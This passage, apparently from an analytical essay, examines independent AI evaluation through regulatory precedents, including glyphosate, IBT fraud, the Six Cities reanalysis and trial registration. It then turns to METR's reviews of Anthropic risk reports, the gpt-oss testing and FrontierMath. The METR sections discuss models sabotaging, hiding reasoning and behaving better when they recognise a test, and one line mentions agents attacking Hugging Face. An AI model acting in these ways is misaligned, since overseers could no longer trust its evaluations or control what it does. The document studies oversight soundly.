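People often attribute the disagreement to the difference between hazard and risk. A hazard is something that can cause harm under some conditions, and risk is how likely that harm is at people's actual exposure. IARC assesses only hazard, and its categories reflect how strong the evidence is, so it puts processed meat in the same category as tobacco even though tobacco kills far more people. EFSA also has to assess risk, and it set an acceptable daily intake for glyphosate of 0.5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight.

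That explains only part of the disagreement. EFSA also said that glyphosate was unlikely to be a cancer hazard, so the two bodies gave different answers to the same question. Their verdicts would have been compatible if EFSA had said that glyphosate could cause cancer but that people ate too little of it to matter. The rest of the disagreement comes from what evidence they used and how they interpreted it.

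IARC allowed its experts to use only evidence that was publicly available in enough detail to examine. They set aside a 2015 review that summarised fourteen long-term animal studies by manufacturers because it did not give enough information to check the findings. They did use some company studies that government bodies had already described in public. EFSA had full reports of the manufacturers' studies because European law requires a company that wants to sell a pesticide to pay for safety tests and submit the results.

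If a panel relies only on public evidence, any scientist can check its reasoning, and no company can influence the verdict with a study that outsiders never see. But this can mean ignoring large, careful experiments, because companies have to follow standard laboratory methods that academics often lack the money and patience for. A panel that accepts confidential studies has more evidence, but much of it comes from a company with a lot to lose, and readers have to trust the panel's account of it.

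The choice of studies can affect a panel's conclusion. In 2019 the agricultural economist Charles Benbrook compared how IARC and the US Environmental Protection Agency, which, like EFSA, reached a reassuring conclusion, had assessed tests of whether the weedkiller glyphosate damages genes. The US agency had relied mostly on unpublished studies commissioned by manufacturers, 99% of which found no damage. IARC had relied mostly on published studies, 70% of which found damage. Benbrook has an interest in the matter, since he has worked as an expert witness for people suing Monsanto. The gap also doesn't prove that the companies' studies were biased, because many of the published studies tested the weedkiller as sold, whose other ingredients may do damage by themselves, and journals are more likely to publish positive results. Still, two panels of equally honest experts who started from those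 two sets of studies would probably have disagreed.

The restriction to published evidence can also exclude results that favour the product. The Agricultural Health Study followed more than 50,000 American pesticide users for many years. Reuters reported in 2017 that Aaron Blair, who chaired IARC's group of experts, had known of unpublished data from the study that showed no link between glyphosate and non-Hodgkin lymphoma. In sworn testimony, he agreed that the data would have made the classification less likely. The researchers published their results in 2018 and found no overall link. Publication also doesn't guarantee that a study is free of company influence. Monsanto's staff, for example, helped to ghostwrite a published review of glyphosate.

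Even where IARC and EFSA had the same animal data, they interpreted it differently. Suppose a laboratory gives four groups of 50 mice no dose, a low dose, a medium dose and a high dose, and finds zero, zero, one and three tumours of a rare kind. One method compares the high-dose group with the undosed group. If the chemical has no effect, there is about a 12% chance that all three tumours in those two groups would be in the high-dose group, which most scientists would not call significant. Another method tests whether tumours become more common as the dose rises. If the chemical has no effect, the chance of a trend at least this steep is about 2%, which most scientists would call significant. IARC gave more weight to such trends. The assessment behind EFSA's conclusion gave more weight to direct comparisons between groups and to how often such tumours appear in untreated mice in other experiments.

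Critics of both verdicts mostly criticized the people involved. Industry supporters pointed to Christopher Portier, a non-voting adviser to IARC's experts. He worked part-time for an environmental group and, soon after the meeting, became a paid consultant to lawyers suing Monsanto. Opponents of glyphosate pointed to EFSA's dependence on manufacturers' data. Who sits on a panel does matter, but if the two groups of experts had swapped places and each body had kept its rules on evidence and statistics, the two verdicts would quite possibly have been the same.

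An AI panel would face the same choice, but with worse options. It could say almost nothing about an unreleased model using only public evidence, but if it accepted whatever the developer submitted, it might rely on tests that nobody else could repeat. It would therefore need the power to request studies the developer hadn't volunteered, and it would have to tell readers which of its conclusions rested on evidence they couldn't see. It should also choose its counting method before it sees the results, because a panel that waited to choose among METR's three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol could have supported almost any conclusion.

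### The EU's scientific panel on AI

The European Union has created a technical panel for the most capable AI models under the AI Act, its law regulating AI. The European Commission's *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025) opened the search for members on 16 June 2025, and the Commission appointed them on 1 June 2026. The panel advises national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose AI models. It advises on subjects including how to evaluate models, which models pose "systemic" risks (roughly, large-scale risks from the most capable models), and what new dangers are emerging.

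The European Commission appointed an Advisory Forum on the same day, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Under the Act, the forum's members represent interests including large companies, start-ups, academics and civil society. The EU has put these stakeholders and the experts in separate bodies, which seems wise because a company's representative can argue openly for its interests in the forum without also voting on whether its model is dangerous.

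artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* sets out how the Commission selects members. There can be up to 60, for renewable terms of two years. Each EU country must have at least one expert and no more than three, and the same goes for the associated countries Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. At least 80% must come from Europe, which leaves no more than 12 places for everyone else if the panel is full. The quotas spread influence and probably make the panel more acceptable to governments. They also restrict the choice of experts in a field where the leading developers, and many of the people who have tested their models, are American or British. The University of Cambridge lists three of its own researchers among the members.

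Under the Act, members must be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. They may not take instructions from anyone and must publicly declare their interests. These rules are stricter than the FDA's practice of granting waivers. But the independence criterion does not mention the evaluators that providers pay. An expert at a testing firm that earns most of its income from one developer might meet the criterion and still have much the same interest in that developer's goodwill as one of its employees. Whether this matters depends on how the AI Office reads the declarations.

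The panel's most distinctive power is the "qualified alert", a formal warning to the AI Office about a particular model. The panel can issue one if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or if it thinks that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk, which the Act presumes when a developer has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. The alert must describe the facts and the reasons for the panel's concern. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information that the panel needs from a developer. This partly answers the problem the glyphosate case raises, since the experts don't have to choose between public evidence and whatever a company offers them. However, the Commission decides whether to make the demand and whether to use its powers after an alert.

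The Act also does not require the Commission to act on an alert or to explain publicly why it has not. The Commission could ignore a secret alert about a named model without outsiders knowing, much as a company could leave METR's pilot without announcing it. A duty to publish each alert after a set period, with trade secrets and dangerous details removed, would make alerts harder to ignore.

The Commission also decides who serves a second term. Like a commercial evaluator hoping for another contract, an expert who hopes to be reappointed after two years has some reason not to embarrass the Commission. The pressure is probably mild, since most members have other jobs and care more about the prestige than the fee. A single, nonrenewable term of four or five years would remove most of that pressure. The vaccine committee's experience suggests that the rules on dismissal deserve at least as much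 attention, because they will matter most when a future Commission is unhappy with the advice.

The panel has hardly any record yet. By early October 2026 its members had been in place for four months, and no qualified alert had become public. The members had plenty to consider that summer, including the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It is too early to tell whether the panel is cautious, still organising itself, or working on something it cannot yet disclose.

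## Peer review and reanalysis

A technical panel depends on the studies it reads, so someone has to check that those studies are sound. The problems a reviewer can find depend mostly on what the reviewer sees. Journal reviewers usually see only the finished article, so they can spot a weak argument but generally can't tell whether the experiments took place.

| What the reviewer sees | Faults the reviewer can find | Faults that stay hidden |
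|---|---|---|
| The report | Weak reasoning, neglected explanations, conclusions that go beyond the results | Invented or omitted results, undisclosed authors |
| Methods and logs, such as protocols, prompts, transcripts and lab notebooks | Tests that nobody ran properly, poor prompting, wrong grading, early stopping | Tests that nobody logged, or whose logs the company held back |
| The original data | Calculation errors, lost records, results that depend on one choice of statistical method | Faulty measurements, people or cases that the study left out |
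| The system itself | Results that don't recur, abilities that the first tester failed to bring out | Differences between the version tested and the version in use |

Researchers call a fresh analysis of someone else's original data a reanalysis, and a repeat of the whole experiment a replication.

Checking logs can take little work. If 5% of a laboratory's records are false, an inspector who picks 60 at random has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of drawing at least one false record, though the inspector still has to recognise it as false. The chance could be zero if the laboratory picks the 60 records.

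### Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories

In the early 1970s, Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT), near Chicago, did perhaps a third of all toxicology testing in the United States. Drug and pesticide makers paid IBT to test their products on animals and sent its reports to regulators, who relied on them when approving the products.

In 1976 Adrian Gross, a pathologist at the FDA, grew suspicious of an IBT rat study of the painkiller naproxen, and inspectors visited the laboratory. They found records marked "TBD/TDA", which meant that an animal's body was too badly decomposed to examine. Staff had replaced dead animals with live ones and written up results for tests they had never done. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) later re-examined IBT's main pesticide studies and judged roughly three-quarters of them invalid. In 1983 a jury convicted three former IBT officials of fraud.

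Regulators had read IBT's reports for years, but inspectors needed the notebooks and tissue samples to discover the fraud. An invented table can look just like a real one, and may even look tidier, because animals in real studies sometimes die unexpectedly.

The FDA responded in 1978 with its Good Laboratory Practice rules, and the EPA adopted similar ones in 1983. A laboratory must write its protocol in advance, put one person in charge of the study, keep the raw data and specimens, and have a quality assurance unit whose staff do not work on the study they check. Government inspectors can visit and compare the report with the records.

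These rules make fabrication much harder, but a laboratory could follow all of them and still run an uninformative study, for example by testing a dose too low to harm any rat. AI developers could adopt much the same rules by keeping every test run, including the failed and abandoned ones, and letting an outsider choose which to inspect. A reader of the final report could then find out whether a clean result came from the first round of testing or a later one.

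### The glyphosate review of 2000

IBT had also done some of the early safety tests on glyphosate, and Monsanto had to replace them. Long afterward, in 2000, the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* published a review of glyphosate's safety by three scientists from outside the company, Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro. They concluded that Roundup posed no health risk to people in normal use. They thanked Monsanto staff for their support but named none of them as authors.

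In 2017, lawsuits by people who blamed Roundup for their cancers made Monsanto's internal emails public. In a 2015 email, Monsanto scientist William Heydens proposed that the company save money on a new paper by doing the writing itself, while outside scientists "would just edit & sign their names so to speak". He added that the company had handled the 2000 review the same way.

The journal retracted the review in late 2025. In the retraction notice, co-editor-in-chief Martin van den Berg wrote that Monsanto employees might have contributed to the text without acknowledgement and that Monsanto might have paid the authors without the article disclosing it. He also objected that the authors had based their conclusion about cancer solely on unpublished Monsanto studies and had left out other long-term studies that already existed. Williams, the only surviving author, did not reply to the journal's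 questions.

Peer reviewers in 2000 had a fair chance of catching the narrow choice of evidence, since they could have checked the references and asked for the missing studies. Because nobody can tell from a manuscript who wrote it, they had almost no chance of catching the hidden authorship, which was discovered only because a court could demand documents.

The retraction doesn't show that glyphosate causes cancer, and the panels that disagreed in 2015 had much more evidence than this one review. But other scientists had cited it for 25 years, including eight years after the emails came out, so the retraction did little to help anyone who had already relied on the review.

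### The Six Cities reanalysis

Both of those failures involved companies that wanted a product to look safe. In a similar dispute in the 1990s, industry was the party asking for someone else's data.

The Harvard Six Cities study followed about 8,100 adults for 14 to 16 years. In 1993 it reported that death rates, adjusted for smoking and other differences, were 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. Two years later, a study using the American Cancer Society's records of more than 500,000 adults found death rates 17% higher in the areas with the most fine-particle pollution than in those with the least. The EPA relied heavily on both studies when it set its first limits on fine particles in 1997.

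Industry groups expected those limits to cost billions of dollars. They argued that the cities differed in many ways besides their air, and that smoking, poverty or some other pollutant might explain the gap. They also objected that nobody outside the research teams could check the analysis. Harvard had refused to release the raw data because it had promised the participants confidentiality. Both sides had a reasonable case. A 26% difference between a handful of cities could easily come from something the researchers hadn't measured well, and people who give a university their medical history don't expect companies to read it.

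*Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence* (Greenbaum, 2022) reports that the EPA, industry and Congress all called for a reanalysis. The Health Effects Institute, which the EPA and the motor industry jointly fund, organised it and chose a team led by Daniel Krewski, a statistician at the University of Ottawa. The original researchers gave the team confidential access to all the data.

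Krewski's team first checked the published numbers by comparing samples of the original questionnaires and death certificates with the computer files, then recalculating the main results. They found a few errors, including a programming fault that had cut short the follow-up of some participants in the Six Cities study. Correcting the errors changed the results little, from 26% to 28% for the Six Cities study and from 17% to 18% for the Cancer Society study.

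The team then challenged the result by using different statistical models, adjusting for factors that the original researchers had not considered, and testing whether other pollutants or regional patterns explained the deaths. In the report published in 2000, the link between particles and mortality held in most of these tests, but it was stronger among people with less education. In the Cancer Society data, sulphur dioxide was also associated with mortality, and adjusting for it weakened the link with particles.

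Many people on both sides found the result credible because they had agreed on who would do the work before anyone knew the answer, and because the original researchers did not control which analyses the team tried. The participants' records stayed private even though outsiders examined them, which shows that confidential data can still be checked.

A reanalysis can't correct faults in the data, however. If the pollution monitors had stood in unrepresentative places, Krewski's team would have used the same bad readings. Checking for such faults required new studies of other people, and Greenbaum lists later projects covering 68 million Americans, 8 million Canadians and 25 million Europeans. The reanalysis also finished three years after the EPA had set its limits, and an AI model might be obsolete after a delay that long.

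### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's risk reports set out why the company believes its models are unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe. METR's *Updates* page lists five reviews of these reports between October 2025 and November 2026. METR mostly reviewed Anthropic's reasoning and documents, and the amount of other material it saw varied widely between reviews.

The first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), assessed the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative. It concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible, mainly on the grounds that the models were unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide their reasoning during such tasks, and were unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

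For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared an unredacted draft, its own internal review and a sample of data from earlier tests. METR also asked the company to confirm a list of assumptions, including that nobody had trained the model to conceal an ability. To catch misrepresentation, METR arranged to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. It completed only one interview before publication and found no substantial inconsistencies. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much the effective computing power behind its models had grown.

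The list of assumptions led to the most important correction. Anthropic first replied that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure matters because a model penalised in training for writing down bad intentions may learn to keep them but stop writing them down, and reading its reasoning would then reveal less. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. A reviewer who had only the report could hardly have found this, and Anthropic's first answer suggests that the people who wrote the report didn't know either.

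An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones. The drop understates the number of changes, because some of the final issues were new. METR still thought that the model might act on bad aims almost by instinct, without reasoning about them in writing, and that it might behave better when it recognised a test, but METR agreed that the risk was low.

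In its March 2026 review of the report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR again worried that the model might recognise tests. It also noted some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed, which suggested there might be more. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, partly because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, evidence that a reviewer working before release would not have had.

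METR was much more critical in May. Anthropic had argued in a February report that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development, citing a survey of its own staff. METR (2026) found the survey too small and its answer options too coarse to reveal much about the risk. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no" and had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially long before it could do the research alone.

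METR accepted the report's conclusion because of evidence from outside the report, including its own evaluations of the model. It would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. Anthropic planned changes to the report, but the updated version of METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still found the conclusion inadequately supported.

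METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 report separately. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions. In a heading in the blog post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi summarizes METR's position as questioning the report's methodology while affirming that the risk was low.

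The other section, on automated research, got a much deeper check. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, drew on a private version of the report and extensive internal data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models had been low as of 15 July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

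Access to the private version made a clear difference here. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares it with the public one. In public, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In private, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. A reader could easily take the public sentence, though it wasn't false, to mean that the threshold was a long way off. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

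METR also did something closer to a reanalysis. Over about 11 weeks, it studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff, and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. According to a passage quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times.

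Unlike Krewski's team, METR could not publish its analyses in full. Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check METR's work. ETV Bharat reported that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised a report with the company's own analysis.

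### The outside review of OpenAI's gpt-oss tests

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, two models that anyone can download and modify. A company can't recall a model like that, so OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Its staff trained the larger model further to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, a method called adversarial fine-tuning. OpenAI judged that even then the model stayed below its "High" threshold in both areas.

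OpenAI asked outsiders to review this work rather than repeat it, arguing that few organisations outside the major AI companies had the infrastructure and expertise for such large experiments. Over several weeks, it shared records of the test runs and details of the fine-tuning, and collected structured recommendations.

The reviewers were METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, a computer scientist. According to OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss, they made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they marked as most urgent. OpenAI added training data on fixing faulty laboratory protocols and created a new test of that skill, using questions the model could not have seen. It also replaced an outdated virology test, tried giving the model stronger tools, and stated more clearly what resources it assumed an attacker would have.

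OpenAI rejected three urgent recommendations, at least in part, and explained why. It took the best of several attempts on only some tests, citing limited resources and small expected gains. It kept one set of protocol questions in the training data, though a reviewer feared this might harm performance elsewhere. It also declined to change how it treated refusals by closed models when comparing them with gpt-oss.

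Several of the reviewers' changes were substantive, since they could have made the model score higher on dangerous tasks. But the reviewers could not tell whether a more skilled team would have pushed gpt-oss over the threshold, because only OpenAI had done the fine-tuning. The model's release partly solves this problem, since anyone with enough computing power can now try, but a worrying result would come too late to stop the release.

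### Does a commissioned review only endorse the developer's framing?

A sceptic could point out that METR repeatedly agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. Anthropic wrote the reports, defined the threats and thresholds, and decided what METR could see. A reviewer who asks whether a report supports its conclusion may never ask what the report should have covered. The tobacco industry's 16 Cities Study could have passed a careful check of its calculations and still addressed a question that suited its sponsor.

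A reviewer's agreement with a claim is stronger evidence if the reviewer would rarely agree with a false one. Suppose you think there is an 80% chance that a developer is right to call its model low-risk, and that the reviewer would agree with 95% of true claims like this. The reviewer's agreement should raise your confidence to 86% if the reviewer would also agree with 60% of false claims, but to 97% if the reviewer would agree with only 10% of them.

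Nobody knows METR's true rate, but the May review suggests that METR is far from a rubber stamp. METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. It also disputed the framing, arguing that the danger could begin well before AI fully automates research. In November it questioned whether Anthropic was still below its own threshold. METR could also simply be right to agree about the overall risk. None of these models has caused a catastrophe, although that is weak evidence about risks that were small to begin with.

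The sceptic has a stronger case about scope. METR could add a missing argument to a section it reviewed, but a review of two sections does not oblige Anthropic to give outsiders access to the rest of its report, or to the company. Somebody other than the developer's management could commission the review and set its limits. One candidate is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members hold no shares in the company and help to choose its board. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the trust may request an outside review of a risk report but had not done so for the August one.

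## Disclosure rules and what they achieve

Peer review lets a few people examine the evidence closely. When METR reads an unredacted report at Anthropic, everyone else still has to judge the outcome from whatever the two organisations choose to publish. Disclosure rules set the minimum they must publish. Such rules cost little and are very popular. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually all policies against conflicts of interest include disclosure.

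### Six things to disclose

Disclosure rules vary a great deal in usefulness, depending on what they cover.

| What someone discloses | What a reader can do with it | What the reader still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Payments and shares | Suspect a bias | How large the bias is, or whether there is one |
| Contract terms | See who could block, delay or end the work | Whether anyone used those powers |
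| Access given and refused | Discount claims that needed evidence the evaluator never saw | What that evidence contained |
| Redactions | Know that something is missing, and perhaps why | What the missing text said |
| Planned tests | Compare the report with the plan | Whether the plan was any good |
| All results, including unfavourable ones | Weigh the findings without relying on the author's selection | Whether the tests themselves were sound |

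Many rules require disclosure of only the information in the first row. In AI, too, the information in the second row is mostly undisclosed, because evaluators' contracts are usually confidential. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), these contracts should settle access rights, the handling of sensitive information, and the evaluator's independence and legal protection. A reader who could see those clauses would know, for example, whether the developer could restrict access after the evaluator started finding problems.

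Disclosing a conflict of interest does not remove it. If leniency is worth $0.8 million in future work to an evaluator, posting its contract online does not change that. Disclosure helps only if it makes someone act differently. Readers might discount the report, or the evaluator might take more care or turn the money down.

### The coin jar experiment

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested how people react to disclosure by asking students to guess the value of six jars of coins. Cain's doctoral thesis of the same title describes the experiment in detail.

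Each of the 147 students played either an adviser or an estimator. Advisers examined every jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and then wrote down a suggested value for an estimator. The estimator saw the jar from about three feet away for about ten seconds before guessing. An estimator could earn $5 for a guess within 50 cents of the true value, less for a worse guess, and nothing for a guess off by more than $5.

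The jars held $18.16 on average. One group of advisers earned more when the estimator guessed accurately. The other two groups had a conflict of interest, because they earned more the further the estimator guessed above the true value, up to $5.50. In one of these groups, the estimator saw the adviser's incentive disclosed in large bold type under the suggestion.

| Average | No conflict | Conflict, not disclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
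|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosure made the advice worse. Cain and colleagues compared advisers' suggestions with their honest private estimates and found that the average exaggeration was $3.32 without disclosure and $7.10 with it. Estimators became more sceptical, since their guesses rose by only $1.33 when the suggestions rose by $4, but their guesses were still further from the truth.

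Cain and colleagues offer two explanations for the advisers' behaviour. An adviser who expects the estimator to discount a suggestion may inflate it to compensate, which they call strategic exaggeration. An adviser may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, which they call moral licensing.

The estimators' problem is that people find it hard to ignore a number they have seen. In another experiment, Cain and Moore asked 112 students factual questions, such as the population of the United States, after suggesting an answer that was 50% too high or too low. They told some students that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, or too low. Students' answers shifted strongly toward the suggestions, and the warnings made no significant difference.

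The coin jar results are less clear-cut than they look in the table. The fall in estimators' earnings narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.052). The students also tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth, and sensibly discounting it could make a guess worse. With disclosure, the average guess was almost exactly right, even though individual guesses were the least accurate of all. Cain and colleagues therefore also measured errors against what advisers without a conflict thought the jars were worth. Disclosure still increased the average error, from $4.52 to $6.20.

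They then ran a second experiment, in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of houses in Pittsburgh. Participants were better at judging these prices, and each pair worked together for four rounds, so an adviser had a reputation to protect. Advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,500 on average. Those with an undisclosed conflict suggested about $236,000, and those who had to write out their conflict by hand suggested about $255,000. The effects on earnings were similar to those in the first experiment.

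### When disclosure improved the advice

The advisers in these experiments could not refuse the conflict of interest. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and George Loewenstein let advisers choose, and found that many who would have to disclose a conflict avoided it so that they had nothing to disclose. Their advice improved as a result. This may be the best argument for disclosing payments in AI, where an evaluator can sometimes refuse a fee, as METR does. The argument is weaker for disclosing access, because an evaluator can't work without it.

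The effect of disclosure also depends on professional norms and the possibility of punishment. In experiments published in 2019, Sah found that disclosure reduced bias in settings where advisers understood that the client's interests came first, apparently because it reminded them of that duty. Bryan Church and Xi Kuang reported in 2009 that disclosure worked better when the recipient could pay to have a misleading adviser punished.

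Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, doubt that such results carry over to real life. They argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Real advisers with a conflict of interest are often sincere, which makes their bias harder to spot and correct. This objection is fair, but experiments in which students guess at coins are also unrealistic.

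In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy used the coin-jar task again, this time with advisers who had reputations at stake. They conclude that compulsory disclosure can make matters worse and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. Competition is unlikely to help much in AI testing, because the evaluator's client is usually the developer, not the people who rely on the report.

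Readers of an AI evaluation have some advantages over the estimators. They can compare reports, ask specialists, take their time and decide in private. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found in 2013 that disclosure made people trust an adviser less but feel more pressure to follow the advice, since refusing could look like an accusation. The pressure eased when people could decide in private.

### Heart trials before and after registration

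Medical researchers must also disclose what they are going to test. They register a trial in a public database before it starts and name its primary outcome, the main result used to judge the treatment. The US register, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000. Leading medical journals began to require registration in 2005, and a 2007 US law extended the duty to register trials and report their results.

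Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for preventing or treating heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 published from 2000 onwards (8%). Researchers had registered the primary outcomes in advance for the later trials but not for the earlier ones.

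Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other measure related to heart disease. If the researchers had been free to pick their main result afterwards, they might have presented about half of the 25 trials as successes, which is not far from the earlier rate.

Even so, a before-and-after comparison can't show that registration caused the change. Ordinary treatment for heart disease improved greatly over those decades, so a new drug had to beat a higher standard. Researchers may also have tested the most promising ideas first. Because registration and the later period coincide completely in this sample, no statistical adjustment can separate their effects. Kaplan and Irvin checked two other explanations and found that the share of trials using a placebo had not changed and that industry co-funding was unrelated to the results.

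All the trials received public money, so this is not direct evidence about company sponsors either. It suggests that researchers whose main funder has nothing to sell can also drift towards favourable results when they are free to choose the outcome measure. Oostrom found that the sponsorship effect was smaller among registered psychiatric trials, which also suggests that this freedom affects results.

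### Why a declared plan restricts a sponsor more

A sponsor that discloses its funding can still choose the question, stop testing when it likes the answer and leave out a bad result, and readers have to guess how far it did so. If it has also declared its plan in advance, it can do these things only by visibly departing from the plan. Readers can then notice that the report has a different main outcome, for example, without knowing the sponsor's motives.

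Someone still has to check published results against what was disclosed. Ben Goldacre and colleagues compared 67 trials in five leading medical journals with their registered plans or protocols and found that 58 had discrepancies serious enough to need a correction.

An AI evaluator could register the tasks, the number of attempts, the tools, the scoring rule and the result that would count as crossing a danger threshold. A developer that tested its safeguards in three rounds of 30 attempts could not then present the last round as the only one.

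A published plan could spoil the test, because a developer that sees the tasks in advance can train its model on them. An evaluator can avoid this by publishing only a cryptographic hash of the plan, a short string of characters computed from the file. The hash reveals practically nothing about the contents, but if anyone later changes a word of the plan, the new version will not match the published hash. A dishonest evaluator could still publish the hashes of ten plans and later reveal only the one that produced the results it wanted. To prevent this, a neutral body would have to keep the register of hashes and count how many each evaluator had filed.

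Registration suits some tests better than others. An evaluator attacking a new model's safeguards has to improvise, so a rigid plan would weaken the attack. The evaluator could instead register a time budget and a promise to report every successful attack, and label everything else as exploration.

### FrontierMath

The best-known disclosure failure in AI testing concerned FrontierMath, a benchmark that compares models on a fixed set of mathematics problems. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, announced it in November 2024. The problems were very hard, and they were new and unpublished so that no model could have learned the answers in training.

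OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's marketing showed o3 scoring 25.2% on FrontierMath, when the previous best was 2%. Around the same time, Epoch AI updated its paper on the benchmark to thank OpenAI for its support. The paper's first four versions had not mentioned the company.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, drew wide attention to the funding in January 2025. It reported that many of the people who had worked on the problems did not know about OpenAI's role, and that Epoch AI had not told them even after the o3 announcement. More than 60 mathematicians had contributed. They had signed confidentiality agreements and been told not to discuss the problems by email in case they leaked, but OpenAI, which wanted to test its own models on the problems, had a copy.

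In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI confirmed that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI had the questions and solutions, except for a set of 50 problems that Epoch AI was still finalising. OpenAI would get only the questions for that set. Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

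Epoch AI also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. It asked before the November announcement but received permission only shortly before the o3 launch. The contract did not stop it from telling contributors that an AI company was paying, however. In a reply to the LessWrong post, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI said it had told some of the mathematicians about the funding, though not systematically and without naming the company. He called this a mistake and said Epoch AI should have negotiated harder.

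OpenAI had agreed, but only verbally, not to train its models on the problems. Several people in the discussion thought this promise did not address the main danger. A company can repeatedly run a benchmark on small experimental models and keep the changes that raise the score. This lets it use the problems to improve its models without training on them, which its rivals cannot do.

There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke its promise. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, thought the 25% score was genuine, but he wrote that Epoch AI had not yet verified it and was still developing the problems it needed to do so. He added that OpenAI had no incentive to lie about such results, which is hard to accept because the score was part of a product launch. In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the released version of o3, which scored about 10%. That doesn't show that the earlier figure was false,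 because OpenAI had tested a different version, probably with more computing power, and on a different selection of problems.

Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and access to the data before they start work, and to publish both. It held back the solutions to 50 problems, which let it run a fairer test, though OpenAI could in principle hire mathematicians to solve them. OpenAI later commissioned a harder set of problems from Epoch AI. The conflict of interest therefore continued, but mathematicians could now consider it when deciding whether to contribute.

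The thank-you note in December disclosed that OpenAI had given "support", but it omitted the most important facts: OpenAI also owned the problems and had the answers.

### AEF-1 and the transparency surveys

Epoch AI negotiated its contract alone, but evaluators have since tried to agree on common terms. In December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum published a voluntary standard, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations* (AEF-1). Staff of METR and Transluce, another testing organisation, helped write it, so evaluators largely set the conditions for their own work.

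A shared minimum standard mainly helps evaluators negotiate with developers. If only one evaluator insists on naming its funder, the developer can hire another that doesn't, but if all of them insist, the developer has to accept the condition or go without an outside test. The standard binds only those who adopt it, and a developer can still look for an evaluator outside the Forum.

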